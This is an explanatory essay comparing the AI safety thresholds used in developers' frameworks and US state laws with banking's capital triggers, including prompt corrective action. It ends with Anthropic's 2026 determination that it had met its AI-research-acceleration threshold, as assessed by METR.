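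Google DeepMind also takes other companies' models into account. If a rival has released an equally capable AI model with weaker safeguards, Google's release is less likely to add much risk, so it may need less protection. This reasoning is correct for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. By contrast, the Basel rules do not loosen one bank's payout limits when another bank has less capital.

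OpenAI has had to work out part of its response as it went along. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary of version 2, noted that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds and did not describe its evaluations in detail. When Astra approached the Critical threshold, OpenAI imposed its strictest security requirements on work with the model and kept many research jobs paused until they could meet those requirements. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

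OpenAI has since moved its checks to earlier in development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training in which a model learns from rewards. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and external release. A threshold that applies only at release would miss a model that does damage during training.

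### Setting a limit on risk itself

A capability threshold does not specify how much danger is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider specifying this directly with a risk threshold, which might, for example, prohibit an AI model from raising the chance of a given harm by more than a given amount. Other industries already set such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. For each nuclear plant, British regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

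The best argument for risk thresholds is that developers accept some risk anyway whenever they release a model. Setting a numerical limit in advance makes it harder for them to decide afterwards that whatever risk the tests found is acceptable. It also lets them change their safeguards as better ones appear, as long as the estimated risk stays under the limit.

Nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk an AI system poses, and a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Someone also has to decide how much risk to accept in return for the technology's benefits. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make that choice.

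For now, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and using capability thresholds to make decisions. Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose society will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic attack enabled by a certain AI model, and that ten groups a year would try to carry one out with its help. Without safeguards, the model must not raise each group's chance of success by more than 1 in 10,000. With safeguards that stop nine out of ten attempts, the limit rises to 1 in 1,000. The calculation gives a capability threshold and the safeguards a model needs if it exceeds that threshold.

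If ten groups a year each had a 10 percent chance of success, the figure in Karnofsky's tripwire, there would be one successful attack a year on average. To reduce that to a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, safeguards would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts.

If 100 groups tried each year instead of ten, the safeguards would have to let through only 1 attempt in 10,000. No one knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten, which is why Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to decide whether to release a model based on a risk estimate alone. Still, to make the estimate, a developer has to say how reliable its safeguards need to be. The current policies are vaguer. Google DeepMind requires an "acceptable" level of remaining risk without giving a number, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make catastrophic harm "significantly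 more likely".

### What the law measures

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, which is easier to check. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and the developer can forecast it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and California's SB 53 at 10²⁶. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 10²⁶ operations would take one chip about 3,200 years and ten thousand chips about 116 days.

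The thresholds lead to different duties. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

California's SB 53 combines its compute threshold with a revenue test of $500 million a year, so that the heaviest duties fall on large companies. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that it also requires annual updates to the frameworks and quarterly summaries for regulators.

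New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

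In the three states, these duties mainly require large companies that carry out large training runs to explain themselves. None requires them to hold a model back. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. Most of the legal trigger's effect on safety therefore depends on the company's own thresholds. California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that went further. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

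Compute is also a rough guide to danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported an estimate that only a few AI models exceeded California's threshold in October 2025. The latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek did not, although US government tests found them far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and to attempts to bypass their restrictions. As training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with fewer operations. Companies may also deliberately stay just below the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report annually on whether the law's definitions need to change.

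Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only as a first filter to pick out AI models that deserve a closer look, and using capability thresholds to decide on safeguards. The state laws fit that advice fairly well, because a false alarm requires only some paperwork and an audit from a company. OpenAI treats the two kinds of threshold separately in its own documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties, depends on the compute thresholds in law, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

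### Setting thresholds without past catastrophes

The error rates for the credit gap came from counting past crises. There have been no catastrophes from AI misuse to count, so the share that a threshold missed cannot be calculated.

False alarms are hard to count too. If a developer finds that its AI model has crossed a biological threshold, adds safeguards, and no attack follows, the threshold may have been too low or the safeguards may have worked. The BIS economists didn't have this problem, because the countercyclical buffer did not exist during the crises they studied and so could not have prevented any.

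A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is small. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 63 percent a year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of three years passing without one. Thirty years without one would be about as likely if the yearly chance were almost 10 percent. AI models also change so quickly that the early years would be weak evidence about the risk in later ones.

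Aviation engineers face a similar problem. Demonstrating a failure rate of one per billion flight hours with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead test components and combine their failure rates, but AI developers cannot take a model apart in this way. OpenAI concedes that it is difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

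Smaller incidents are the most promising substitute. Developers could compare predictions from their tests with the misuse they later detect, and the incident reports that state laws require should give regulators some of the same information. Singer and colleagues consider producing such evidence a main purpose of California's law. But people who misuse AI for fraud or hacking are not representative of people who would build a biological weapon, so even many incidents would leave the most serious threshold poorly tested.

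In 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 experts to say what they want from AI thresholds, and 166 answered (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Participants generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, such as deciding when an AI model needs closer study, when it needs more safeguards, or when development should pause. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, that have a stated justification, and that account for uncertainty. The researchers also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but they do not list that among the qualities participants generally agreed on.

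The experts did not want companies or governments to set thresholds alone, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. They disagreed about how large a role compute should play, but most thought it should never be the only basis for calling a model unacceptably risky. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool, and the survey may have understated these doubts because it included no direct question about whether thresholds were appropriate. Most agreed that a company should tell the public and key stakeholders when one of its models crosses a threshold, but the experts did not agree on what else the company should have to do.

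## Prompt corrective action: a mandatory rule that acted too late

Congress enacted prompt corrective action in 1991, and India later adopted a rule of the same name. The rule is much stricter than the countercyclical buffer. Once a bank's capital falls far enough, regulators have to act, and at the lowest level they generally have to close the bank. Between 2006 and 2010, hundreds of American banks fell below the rule's thresholds, and auditors looked up what happened to each one. Auditors could count the bank failures that the thresholds missed, but nobody can do the same for the catastrophes that an AI threshold would have missed.

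### Forbearance in the savings and loan crisis

Congress made the rule mandatory because regulators in the 1980s had so often chosen to wait. Savings and loans are lenders that take deposits and mostly finance homes. Between 1980 and 1994, 1,295 of them closed or received financial help, as did 1,617 banks, at a cost of $197.6 billion. According to the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve's *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), regulators worked with the managers of troubled institutions for long periods in the hope that the institutions would grow out of their problems. (The FDIC, or Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, insures deposits and also supervises many banks.)

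Deposit insurance made it dangerous for regulators to wait. Suppose a bank with $1 million of capital left makes a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing $10 million. The bet is worth nothing on average, but the owners would gain $10 million if it succeeded and lose only $1 million if it failed. The insurance fund would have to cover the other $9 million.

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined the examination and enforcement files of 72 banks, randomly selected from those with poor supervisory ratings in January 1988. It concluded that regulators should have been more forceful with 37 of them. These banks had left known problems uncorrected, ignored earlier enforcement actions or repeatedly broken banking rules. Regulators preferred to cooperate with managers and worried that a public enforcement action would scare off investors who might supply new capital.

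Forceful action by regulators seemed to help. They had taken the strongest available action at 15 of the 22 banks that both rebuilt their capital and fixed the underlying problem, and had held back at 14 of the 20 that did neither. The analysts could see from the files how each bank had turned out, so hindsight may have exaggerated the pattern.

The files also showed that capital usually fell last, after bad managers had lent carelessly, loans had gone unpaid and earnings had fallen. At least a year before the date GAO used to draw its sample, examiners had reported serious asset problems at 61 percent of the banks and earnings problems at 71 percent.

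GAO therefore proposed a series of "tripwires". The earliest would require regulators to act against weak internal controls before they led to heavy losses. Regulators objected that they could not put a number on the quality of management and needed to judge each bank on its own facts. Congress adopted part of the proposal in the 1991 law, which required regulators to act when a bank's capital was low and to write separate standards for other aspects of banking, including numerical ones for asset quality and earnings. In 1994, after concerns about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the requirement that any of these standards be numerical. Regulators then issued general guidelines, which they rarely enforced, so capital was the only mandatory trigger left.

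### The five capital categories

These categories were in force when GAO studied the rule in 2011:

| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio: Tier 1 capital, % of all assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 or more | 6 or more | 5 or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 or more | 4 or more | 4 or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8 | below 4 | below 4 |
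| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6 | below 3 | below 3 |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | tangible equity of 2% of all assets or less |

Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' equity, while total capital also includes weaker kinds, such as some long-term debt. A bank must meet all three minimums to count as well or adequately capitalized.

GAO gives the example of a fast-growing bank with capital ratios of 9, 6 and 3.5 percent. The first two are high enough, but the bank still counts as undercapitalized because the third, its leverage ratio, is too low. If the bank had $100 million of assets, it would have $3.5 million of Tier 1 capital. For that to be 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets, those assets would have to total only about $58 million, so regulators would be treating much of what the bank owns as fairly safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*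 (2026) describes the leverage ratio as a backstop in case the risk weights are wrong, as they were for highly rated mortgage securities before 2008.

An undercapitalized bank has to stop paying dividends, limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. It also loses access to brokered deposits, volatile funding that troubled banks might use to try to grow out of their problems. If its capital falls to the next level down, regulators must also restrict executives' pay and take at least one further step, such as ordering the bank to sell new shares or replace its directors. Regulators generally have to close a critically undercapitalized bank within 90 days. To take longer, they need the FDIC's agreement and must record their reasons.

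The basic restrictions take effect by law as soon as a bank enters a category, whether or not a regulator wants to impose them. Regulators may also move a bank down one category for unsafe practices, whatever its capital. Between January 2006 and March 2010, only one of the four federal regulators used this power, and it did so twice.

### What happened to 569 banks

GAO followed every bank that fell into one of the three lower categories between January 2006 and September 2010. There were 569:

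| Outcome by the end of September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved, often through a merger, at little or no cost to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open, adequately capitalized and off the problem list | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without first falling into any of the three categories. The fund held $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 and had a deficit of about $21 billion by the end of 2009.

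Regulators had mostly followed the rule. The inspectors general found that regulators closed 105 of 117 critically undercapitalized banks within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. That was an improvement on the 1980s, when they could leave such banks open for years.

But by the time the rule applied, most of these banks were beyond saving. Nearly half of those that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. In a sample of 120 failed banks, the inspectors general found that the median bank became undercapitalized 107 days before it failed. A bank has 45 days to submit its capital plan, which would leave the median bank about two months to carry it out. Of 108 failed banks, 20 dropped straight from one of the top two categories into the lowest, skipping the intermediate steps.

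The size of the losses suggests that reported capital lagged far behind the banks' actual condition. A bank that closes with equity worth 2 percent of its assets should, on paper, be able to repay all its depositors, but the median loss to the insurance fund was 27.7 percent of a failed bank's assets. Some of this came from closing banks and selling their assets in a terrible market, but much of it probably came from losses the banks had not yet reported. The leverage ratios in the table are only one percentage point apart, so raising each by a point or two would have done little about losses of nearly 28 percent.

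### Why capital falls late

A loan can go bad long before it reduces a bank's capital. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $8 million of capital, and builders who owe it $20 million stop paying. Its capital stays the same until the bank recognizes a loss on the loans. If it then writes off $5 million, its leverage ratio falls from 8 percent to about 3.2 percent. Writing off another $2 million reduces the ratio to about 1.1 percent. The bank has gone from the highest leverage category to the lowest in two write-offs, although the builders may have stopped paying a year earlier.

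Banks tend to put off these write-offs. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Between 2008 and November 2010, half of the FDIC-supervised banks rated 5 and 43 percent of those rated 4 had to make material corrections to their financial reports. The corrections generally reduced reported capital and often followed an examination that had found more bad loans.

Unpaid loans gave a much earlier warning. GAO compared the banks that eventually failed with a group of healthy ones:

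| Quarter | Bad loans at banks that later failed, % of assets | Bad loans at healthy banks, % of assets |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 Q1 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 2006 Q4 | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| 2007 Q4 | 3.18 | 1.00 |
| 2008 Q4 | 8.66 | 2.19 |
| 2009 Q2 | 11.28 | 2.98 |

By the end of 2007, the banks that later failed had three times as many bad loans as the healthy ones. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010.

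GAO also built a statistical model of which indicators predicted bank failure within a year. The baseline chance was about 2.8 percent. An increase of one standard deviation raised it to 7.8 percent for bad loans and to 3.7 percent for the concentration of lending in a few sectors. Holding more securities, which a bank can sell quickly to repay depositors, lowered it to 2.3 percent. Earnings also helped predict failure.

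The model even identified many of the banks that the capital thresholds missed. In early 2008, its estimated chance of failure within a year averaged about 20 percent for banks that later failed without triggering the rule, against about 3 percent for healthy banks. GAO had taken most of its indicators from research published in the 1990s, so it had not simply chosen indicators that fit this crisis.

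Acting on such predictions would mean many false alarms. If regulators had to intervene whenever a bank's chance of failing within a year reached 20 percent, four out of five banks at that threshold would have survived the year without intervention. Whether that is too many depends on what the regulators have to do. An extra examination is a small burden, but making a sound bank stop lending would hurt its customers.

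Using their existing methods, examiners noticed that many of these banks were in trouble before they failed. GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that regulators had put 82.5 percent of them on a watch or review list in the two years before they failed. For those banks, the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. In the inspectors general's sample, examiners had downgraded the median bank to a rating of 4 or 5 about nine months before it failed, more than five months before it became undercapitalized.

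Regulators often took little action in that time. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before they failed. Regulators were not obliged to act on the early information they had, because the mandatory rule depended on information that came late.

AI incident reports could have the same weakness as capital ratios. People can misuse a model only once they have access to it, so a trigger based on incidents would be activated after some of the harm had occurred. A developer can test what a model can do before releasing it, which makes test results more like the figures on bad loans.

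### The regulators' defense

Regulators told GAO that the rule had still been useful. State officials under pressure to keep a bank open could point to a law that required them to close it. The 90-day deadline gave potential buyers time to inspect the bank's books, which FDIC officials said led to higher bids. Healthy banks also held extra capital to stay well above the thresholds. As for the failures, regulators said the rule had not been designed for a downturn as steep as the one that began in 2007.

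The insurance fund's median loss was 27.7 percent of assets on failed banks that had gone through the prompt corrective action process and 29.1 percent on the 25 that failed without entering it. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the process was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 25 banks in the comparison group, GAO could easily have missed a modest reduction in losses, but a large one looks unlikely.

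This comparison does not account for the extra capital that banks held to avoid the rule. A bank that survived because it raised capital in 2005 to stay clear of the thresholds does not appear among the failures. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, partly credited the rule for the absence of bank failures between mid-2004 and early 2007. That may be right, although the economy was also strong in those years.

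The argument about the steep downturn is weaker. Bad loans at the failing banks had been building up since 2006, so the decline looked sudden mainly in the capital figures. The Comptroller noted that nearly all of a group of 45 national banks that failed between January 2008 and July 2010 had been far above the "well capitalized" level a year before failing. Even a much higher threshold would have given less than a year's warning at most of them.

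The Federal Reserve, another of the regulators, added that limited access to new capital hindered troubled banks' recovery more than any weakness in the rule did. Investors were scarce, but that is a good reason to make weak banks raise capital earlier, before so many others need it too. GAO also pointed out that such a rule matters most in a banking crisis.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

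In March 2023, two much larger banks failed when the economy was not in recession. Silicon Valley Bank, with $209 billion in assets, closed on March 10, and Signature Bank, with $110 billion, closed two days later.

Neither bank was short of capital by the rule's measures. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), Common Equity Tier 1 capital at the end of 2022, ten weeks before the failures, was 12 percent of risk-weighted assets at Silicon Valley Bank's parent company and 10 percent at Signature. A bank needs 6.5 percent to count as well capitalized, so regulators had no reason based on these ratios to invoke prompt corrective action.

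Silicon Valley Bank's losses came from long-term bonds rather than unpaid loans. It had bought the bonds when interest rates were low, and they lost value when rates rose. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year, for example, is worth about $76 per $100 of face value once new bonds pay 4.5 percent. The bank could leave such losses out of its capital ratio until it sold the bonds. Most of its deposits came from businesses with venture capital funding, and a large share exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit. Those customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly once they doubted the bank, and mass withdrawals would force it to sell the bonds. Signature also relied on uninsured deposits, including some from the digital asset industry, which began withdrawing money in 2022.

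Between 2019 and 2021, assets grew by 198 percent at Silicon Valley Bank and 134 percent at Signature, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks.

Supervisors had found serious problems, but they moved slowly. GAO reported in April 2023 that an August 2021 review of Silicon Valley Bank had found "foundational shortcomings" in how the bank prepared for withdrawals. Before the review, the bank had faced lighter requirements for a period after size thresholds changed in 2018. A year after the review, the Federal Reserve announced it would start an informal enforcement action, but it had not completed the document when the bank failed. In 2019, the FDIC downgraded Signature's rating for liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, but it took its first enforcement action only the day before the bank closed.

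The FDIC initially estimated that the two failures would cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion. Most of that was for protecting uninsured depositors, a cost the FDIC has to recover from other banks through a special charge. GAO's second *Bank Supervision* report of 2024 put the remaining loss at $3.2 billion.

### The call for other triggers

In 2011, GAO asked regulators to consider mandatory triggers based on something other than capital. It also surveyed 29 regulators, researchers and industry representatives, and 23 of them wanted to change the rule. Of the 28 who answered a question about a trigger based on asset quality, 26 thought such a trigger would help. The regulators set up a working group, which decided not to recommend new triggers to Congress. Federal Reserve officials later told GAO that they had not carefully considered the advantages and disadvantages of new triggers.

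In March 2024, GAO took the proposal to Congress, suggesting that it require early action based on indicators such as interest rate risk, concentrated lending and poor management. FDIC officials agreed that such triggers could help banks avoid the mistakes behind the recent failures and would be cheap to introduce. They mainly worried that the indicators that mattered in past crises might not matter in the next one.

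The events of 2023 show that this is a serious objection. Bad loans were a good predictor in 2008, but a trigger based on them would probably have missed Signature. The day before Signature failed, the FDIC cut its overall rating from 2 to 5 but still gave its assets a satisfactory 2. A trigger based on the liquidity rating could have caught Signature in 2019, but it would have missed Silicon Valley Bank, which had the best possible liquidity rating in early 2021 and the second-best after its downgrade in June 2022. Rapid growth and uninsured deposits would have pointed to both banks, but those indicators are easier to choose in hindsight.

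Regulators could instead base a trigger on how long a bank leaves a known problem unsolved, which wouldn't require them to predict the cause of the next crisis. The FDIC adopted a mild version in August 2023, when it told examiners to consider enforcement if a serious problem remained at the end of an examination cycle. GAO found that under this guidance, examiners would have considered action against Signature as early as 2019, although they could still have decided against it. FDIC officials said they planned to require such escalation. Examiners might become more reluctant to record a problem if doing so set a deadline for escalation.

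The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the financial crisis, already requires the Federal Reserve to set earlier triggers for intervention at large banks, using other financial measures alongside capital. The Fed proposed a rule in 2012, but GAO reported in November 2024 that it had still not been finalized. Fed officials said that other rules achieved much of the same purpose, but acknowledged that the Fed had not implemented some substantive parts of the law.

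Congress had not acted on GAO's proposal as of February 2026. On August 7, 2026, Federal Reserve staff told GAO that they were still evaluating their procedures for deciding when a concern should lead to enforcement.

The five categories still depend entirely on capital. Since GAO's 2011 study, regulators have raised some of the thresholds, including the Tier 1 ratio for a well-capitalized bank, from 6 to 8 percent. But the Congressional Research Service reported in July 2026 that the rules regulators had issued or proposed since 2025 would together reduce the amount of capital banks must hold.

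## Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold: measuring a capability in time

A bank's capital ratio falls only after its loans have gone bad, so a rule triggered by the ratio acts late. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its policy allows the threshold to be met by a forecast as well as a measurement, and on November 10 the company announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The case is the most detailed public record so far of a developer approaching and crossing an AI threshold.

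### What counts as doubled progress

Anthropic watches AI research closely because faster AI progress could very quickly bring on every other danger its policy covers. Under the version of the policy in effect since July, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also do so if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, a condition that mattered in 2026.

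For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the baseline pace. The baseline is the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research rather than more staff or compute. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

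Anthropic uses "double the pace" to mean that one year brings the progress that would otherwise take two. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81, so a year of doubled progress is equivalent to roughly an 81-fold increase.

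Researchers would have to become much more than twice as productive to achieve this. If compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so extra labor alone has diminishing returns. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labor and experiments matter equally. Progress then grows with the square root of labor, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labor.

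Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, estimates the initial requirement at four to nine times the labor. She thinks it has since risen to perhaps ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. This is close to her estimate, which is encouraging for her model, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

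In July, Anthropic also clarified that AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, and AI restores it to normal, AI is doubling the pace. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as met, because progress might just continue at a steady rate. The company wants to detect the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and it concedes that this has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

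### What Anthropic knew before November

In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Its tests of research ability had become too easy for its models, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR recommended adding leading indicators, which change before the effects people ultimately care about.

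By August, Anthropic had some indicators. In the public version of its next risk report, it wrote that they pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had come from causes other than AI, but it believed AI had since been a key reason the faster pace continued. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was also less confident than before that it was still below the threshold.

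*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public wording was accurate as a best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold.

Anthropic would probably have had to act in August if it had used the standard that OpenAI applied to Astra that month. OpenAI tightened its monitoring because it could not rule out that Astra was over the threshold, whereas Anthropic's threshold is met only when the company determines that it is. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared stronger than its best released one. The company did not plan to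 release the model, but it was not slowing development broadly either.

On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still described the models' effect on the company's research as in line with current trends. The current trend was already close to the threshold, so this description was less reassuring than it sounds.

Anthropic made its next disclosures to investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and on October 26 it filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which has to describe the risks to the business. According to Zinner, who traces the successive versions, the company first warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that it had already been late to notice one, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

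### METR's investigation

Three days later, METR published two documents. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated how fast the company was improving its models. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what Anthropic had claimed in August.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team worked inside the company between August 12 and October 29, putting in as many hours as roughly 2.5 full-time employees would. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

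The main public measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the scores' rate of increase since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
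| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The data cannot show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on, because even after a year of faster progress, the confidence interval runs from well below two to well above it. The lower figure for all developers is another reason for caution. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is an artifact, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

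The retrospective exercise came just as close to the threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private August report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In Anthropic's own example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for an acceleration of two. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

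METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15, the report's cutoff date, was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. Cotra concluded in November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, but she was using data up to October, so both views could be right if the crossing came after July 15.

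### Which baseline, and how much is due to AI

The choice of baseline matters a great deal because AI progress had sped up before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. Nearly all of METR's baseline period falls after that change. If Anthropic's models had followed the same pattern as the industry's best, their current pace would be about 3.6 times their pace in the years before 2024.

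Anthropic's threshold rightly uses the faster baseline. Epoch AI links the 2024 change to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Progress can therefore nearly double because people find a better way to train models, without AI doing much of the research, and a rule based on pace alone would have given a false alarm.

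Someone has to estimate AI's share of the speedup. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80 percent, although other causes probably helped to start it in late 2025. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this.

A rough calculation from METR's central figures shows why AI's share of the speedup matters. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times its fastest earlier pace, the extra progress is 0.9. If AI supplies 80 percent of that, or 0.72, the pace without AI would be about 1.18. The actual pace is then about 1.6 times what Anthropic could have expected without AI, which is less than double. The figures are far too uncertain to settle whether AI had doubled the pace, but they fit Anthropic's decision to rely on expectations.

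Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This finding is relevant to the threshold's last condition, that the trend should lead to greater acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

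### Meeting a threshold by forecast

On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in its system card that it was uncertain but did not think the model had met the threshold. METR (2026) had examined the model in September and found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

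The next day, Anthropic announced in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. The amendment also removed a sentence saying that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. They would still confuse anyone who read only one of them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sharply criticized how the system card handled the question.

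Anthropic had a good reason to use a forecast, because much of its evidence came from lagging indicators, as it acknowledged in the filing. A benchmark score measures a finished model, so it reflects research that people and AI systems did months earlier. Distinguishing a faster trend from one unusually good result also takes several models.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an index normally rises by 1 point a month, and on January 1 the pace of research doubles. New research takes four months to show up in a finished, tested model, so the scores stay on the old trend until May. After that, they pull ahead of it by 1 point a month. If individual scores vary by 3 points for unrelated reasons, the change will not stand out until August. By then the company has done in seven months the research that would have taken 14 months at the old pace.

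People outside the company see the change even later. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the trend jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise did not change. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

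A forecast can remove this delay, because a company can consider research results, planned training runs and unfinished models before they affect any benchmark score. A forecast can also be badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026. A trigger based on that forecast would not have come close to activating.

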